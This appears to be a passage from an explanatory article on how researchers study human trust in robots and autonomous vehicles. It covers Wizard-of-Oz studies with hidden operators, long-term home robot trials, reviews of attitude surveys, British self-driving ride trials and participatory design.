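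Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had repeatedly blocked, kicked or punched a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Most said they did it because they were curious about how the robot would react or were enjoying themselves. Stepping in front of a robot to see whether it will stop suggests that a child has not yet decided whether to trust it. A count of such incidents measures how often people interfere with robots, but not how many people distrust them.

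### When a person is secretly in control

Rothenbücher's disguised driver is an example of the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a machine that seems to act by itself. The name comes from the character in *The Wizard of Oz* who operates a fake wizard from behind a curtain. The method lets researchers study machines that nobody can build yet, keeps unfinished software away from the public, and helps give every participant much the same experience.

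Studies of trust in autonomy run into problems when a hidden human operator controls the supposedly autonomous car. An operator who sees a child hesitate at the kerb may slow down earlier than any software would. Participants who trust the car are then responding to human judgement that they mistake for the machine's. Others may guess that somebody is in control and trust that person. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they believed, but the question itself may make them suspicious. These studies also cannot show whether trust is well calibrated, because there is no autonomous system whose reliability researchers could compare it with.

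Researchers can make a hidden operator behave more like the machine by providing only the information its sensors would supply and fixed rules for responding. Rothenbücher's driver had trained to imitate an autonomous system. A hidden operator is less of a problem when the product being studied really uses one. People with a home robot like 1X's NEO will depend partly on remote staff, so researchers studying their trust should include those staff and tell the owners when a person is in control.

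On the British rides in 2022, by contrast, passengers could see the safety operators on board, so the rides could not show how anyone would have felt without them. Passengers accepted that the vehicles were safe in those conditions, but a minority took the operators' presence as a sign that the technology was far from ready.

### Living with a robot

A household robot may stay for years, much longer than an encounter in the street lasts. Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk placed 70 autonomous robots in people's homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why some people refused to use them or gave them up. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), they concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, and useful to keep them using it over time.

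A single laboratory session could not have revealed this change. The change also shows that giving up a robot is poor evidence of distrust. An owner may trust her robot to read out the weather correctly but stop using it because her phone does the same thing.

Keeping a robot is poor evidence of trust. In *The Robot That Stayed* (2025), Zhao Zhao and Rhonda McEwen revisited families who had received a reading robot for their children about four years earlier. Most still had it, even though the children had outgrown its stories. A family may keep an old robot for sentimental reasons without relying on it.

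The main weakness of home studies is that people willing to have both a robot and researchers in their home are unusual. Those who dislike the robot may also drop out, leaving more contented owners to answer the final questionnaire. The results may not apply to newer machines either. Trust may matter much more in deciding whether to keep a humanoid that carries hot pans than a small talking robot, because the humanoid can burn its owner as well as disappoint her.

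### Imagined, filmed and live encounters

Many studies of trust in robots give participants only a description or a video of a robot. In 2020 Stanislava Naneva and colleagues published a systematic review of 97 studies of attitudes to social robots, with more than 13,000 participants in total. They converted the results to a common scale from −1 to 1, treated trust separately from attitudes, anxiety and acceptance, and examined whether results varied with the type of exposure to a robot. Overall, people had positive attitudes and were willing to interact with the robots.

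Comparing studies in which people meet a robot with studies in which they read about one can suggest that exposure matters, but cannot isolate its effect, because the robots and the participants also differ. Researchers who bring a robot into a room tend to choose one that works and is safe to stand beside, while those who write a description can choose any robot. A fair test would randomly assign people to read about, watch or meet the same robot doing the same thing.

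After the 2022 British rides, the Department for Transport concluded that riding increased workshop participants' comfort more than information alone. Women were less comfortable than men at first but about equally comfortable afterwards. Members of the public who rode without attending the workshops also became more comfortable on average. However, 450 of them answered the survey before riding and only 352 answered the one afterwards, so the average may leave out some who disliked the ride.

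Live encounters can also lower expectations. In 2018 people in Milton Keynes rode in pods at ten miles an hour and struggled to imagine using them for anything but short trips, such as airport shuttles. At Millbrook, people sat in the back of a highly automated car with a safety driver, and the technology seemed less ready than they had thought. Much of what participants knew beforehand came from the media and science fiction. If a ride corrects an exaggerated idea of what a car can do, it may improve calibration while making people less enthusiastic.

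Imagined encounters are still useful early in a design, before there is a vehicle to ride in. One use is participatory design, in which future users help create the product. For *Information vs situation* (2025), researchers at Uppsala University showed a small group pictures of two situations. In one, another car cut in on a motorway. In the other, the participants' own car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. Some participants wanted a simple display that would explain the car's actions only in an emergency, while others wanted to see everything the car was processing.

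The researchers then tested both designs online with 206 people, nearly all of them active drivers. The amount of information significantly affected how much people trusted the car and how comfortable they felt. But the participants were looking at pictures, and they may want a different display when they are riding in a car that brakes for no apparent reason.

Participatory design also tends to serve the people who take part, who for a car are usually its drivers or passengers. Hjemly and Alsos argue that designers should involve bystanders as well. They describe a proposed system that lets pedestrians use hand gestures to signal a car to stop or keep moving, and point out that it depends on pedestrians being able to make the gestures. A pedestrian carrying a shopping bag in each hand could have raised this problem during the design process.
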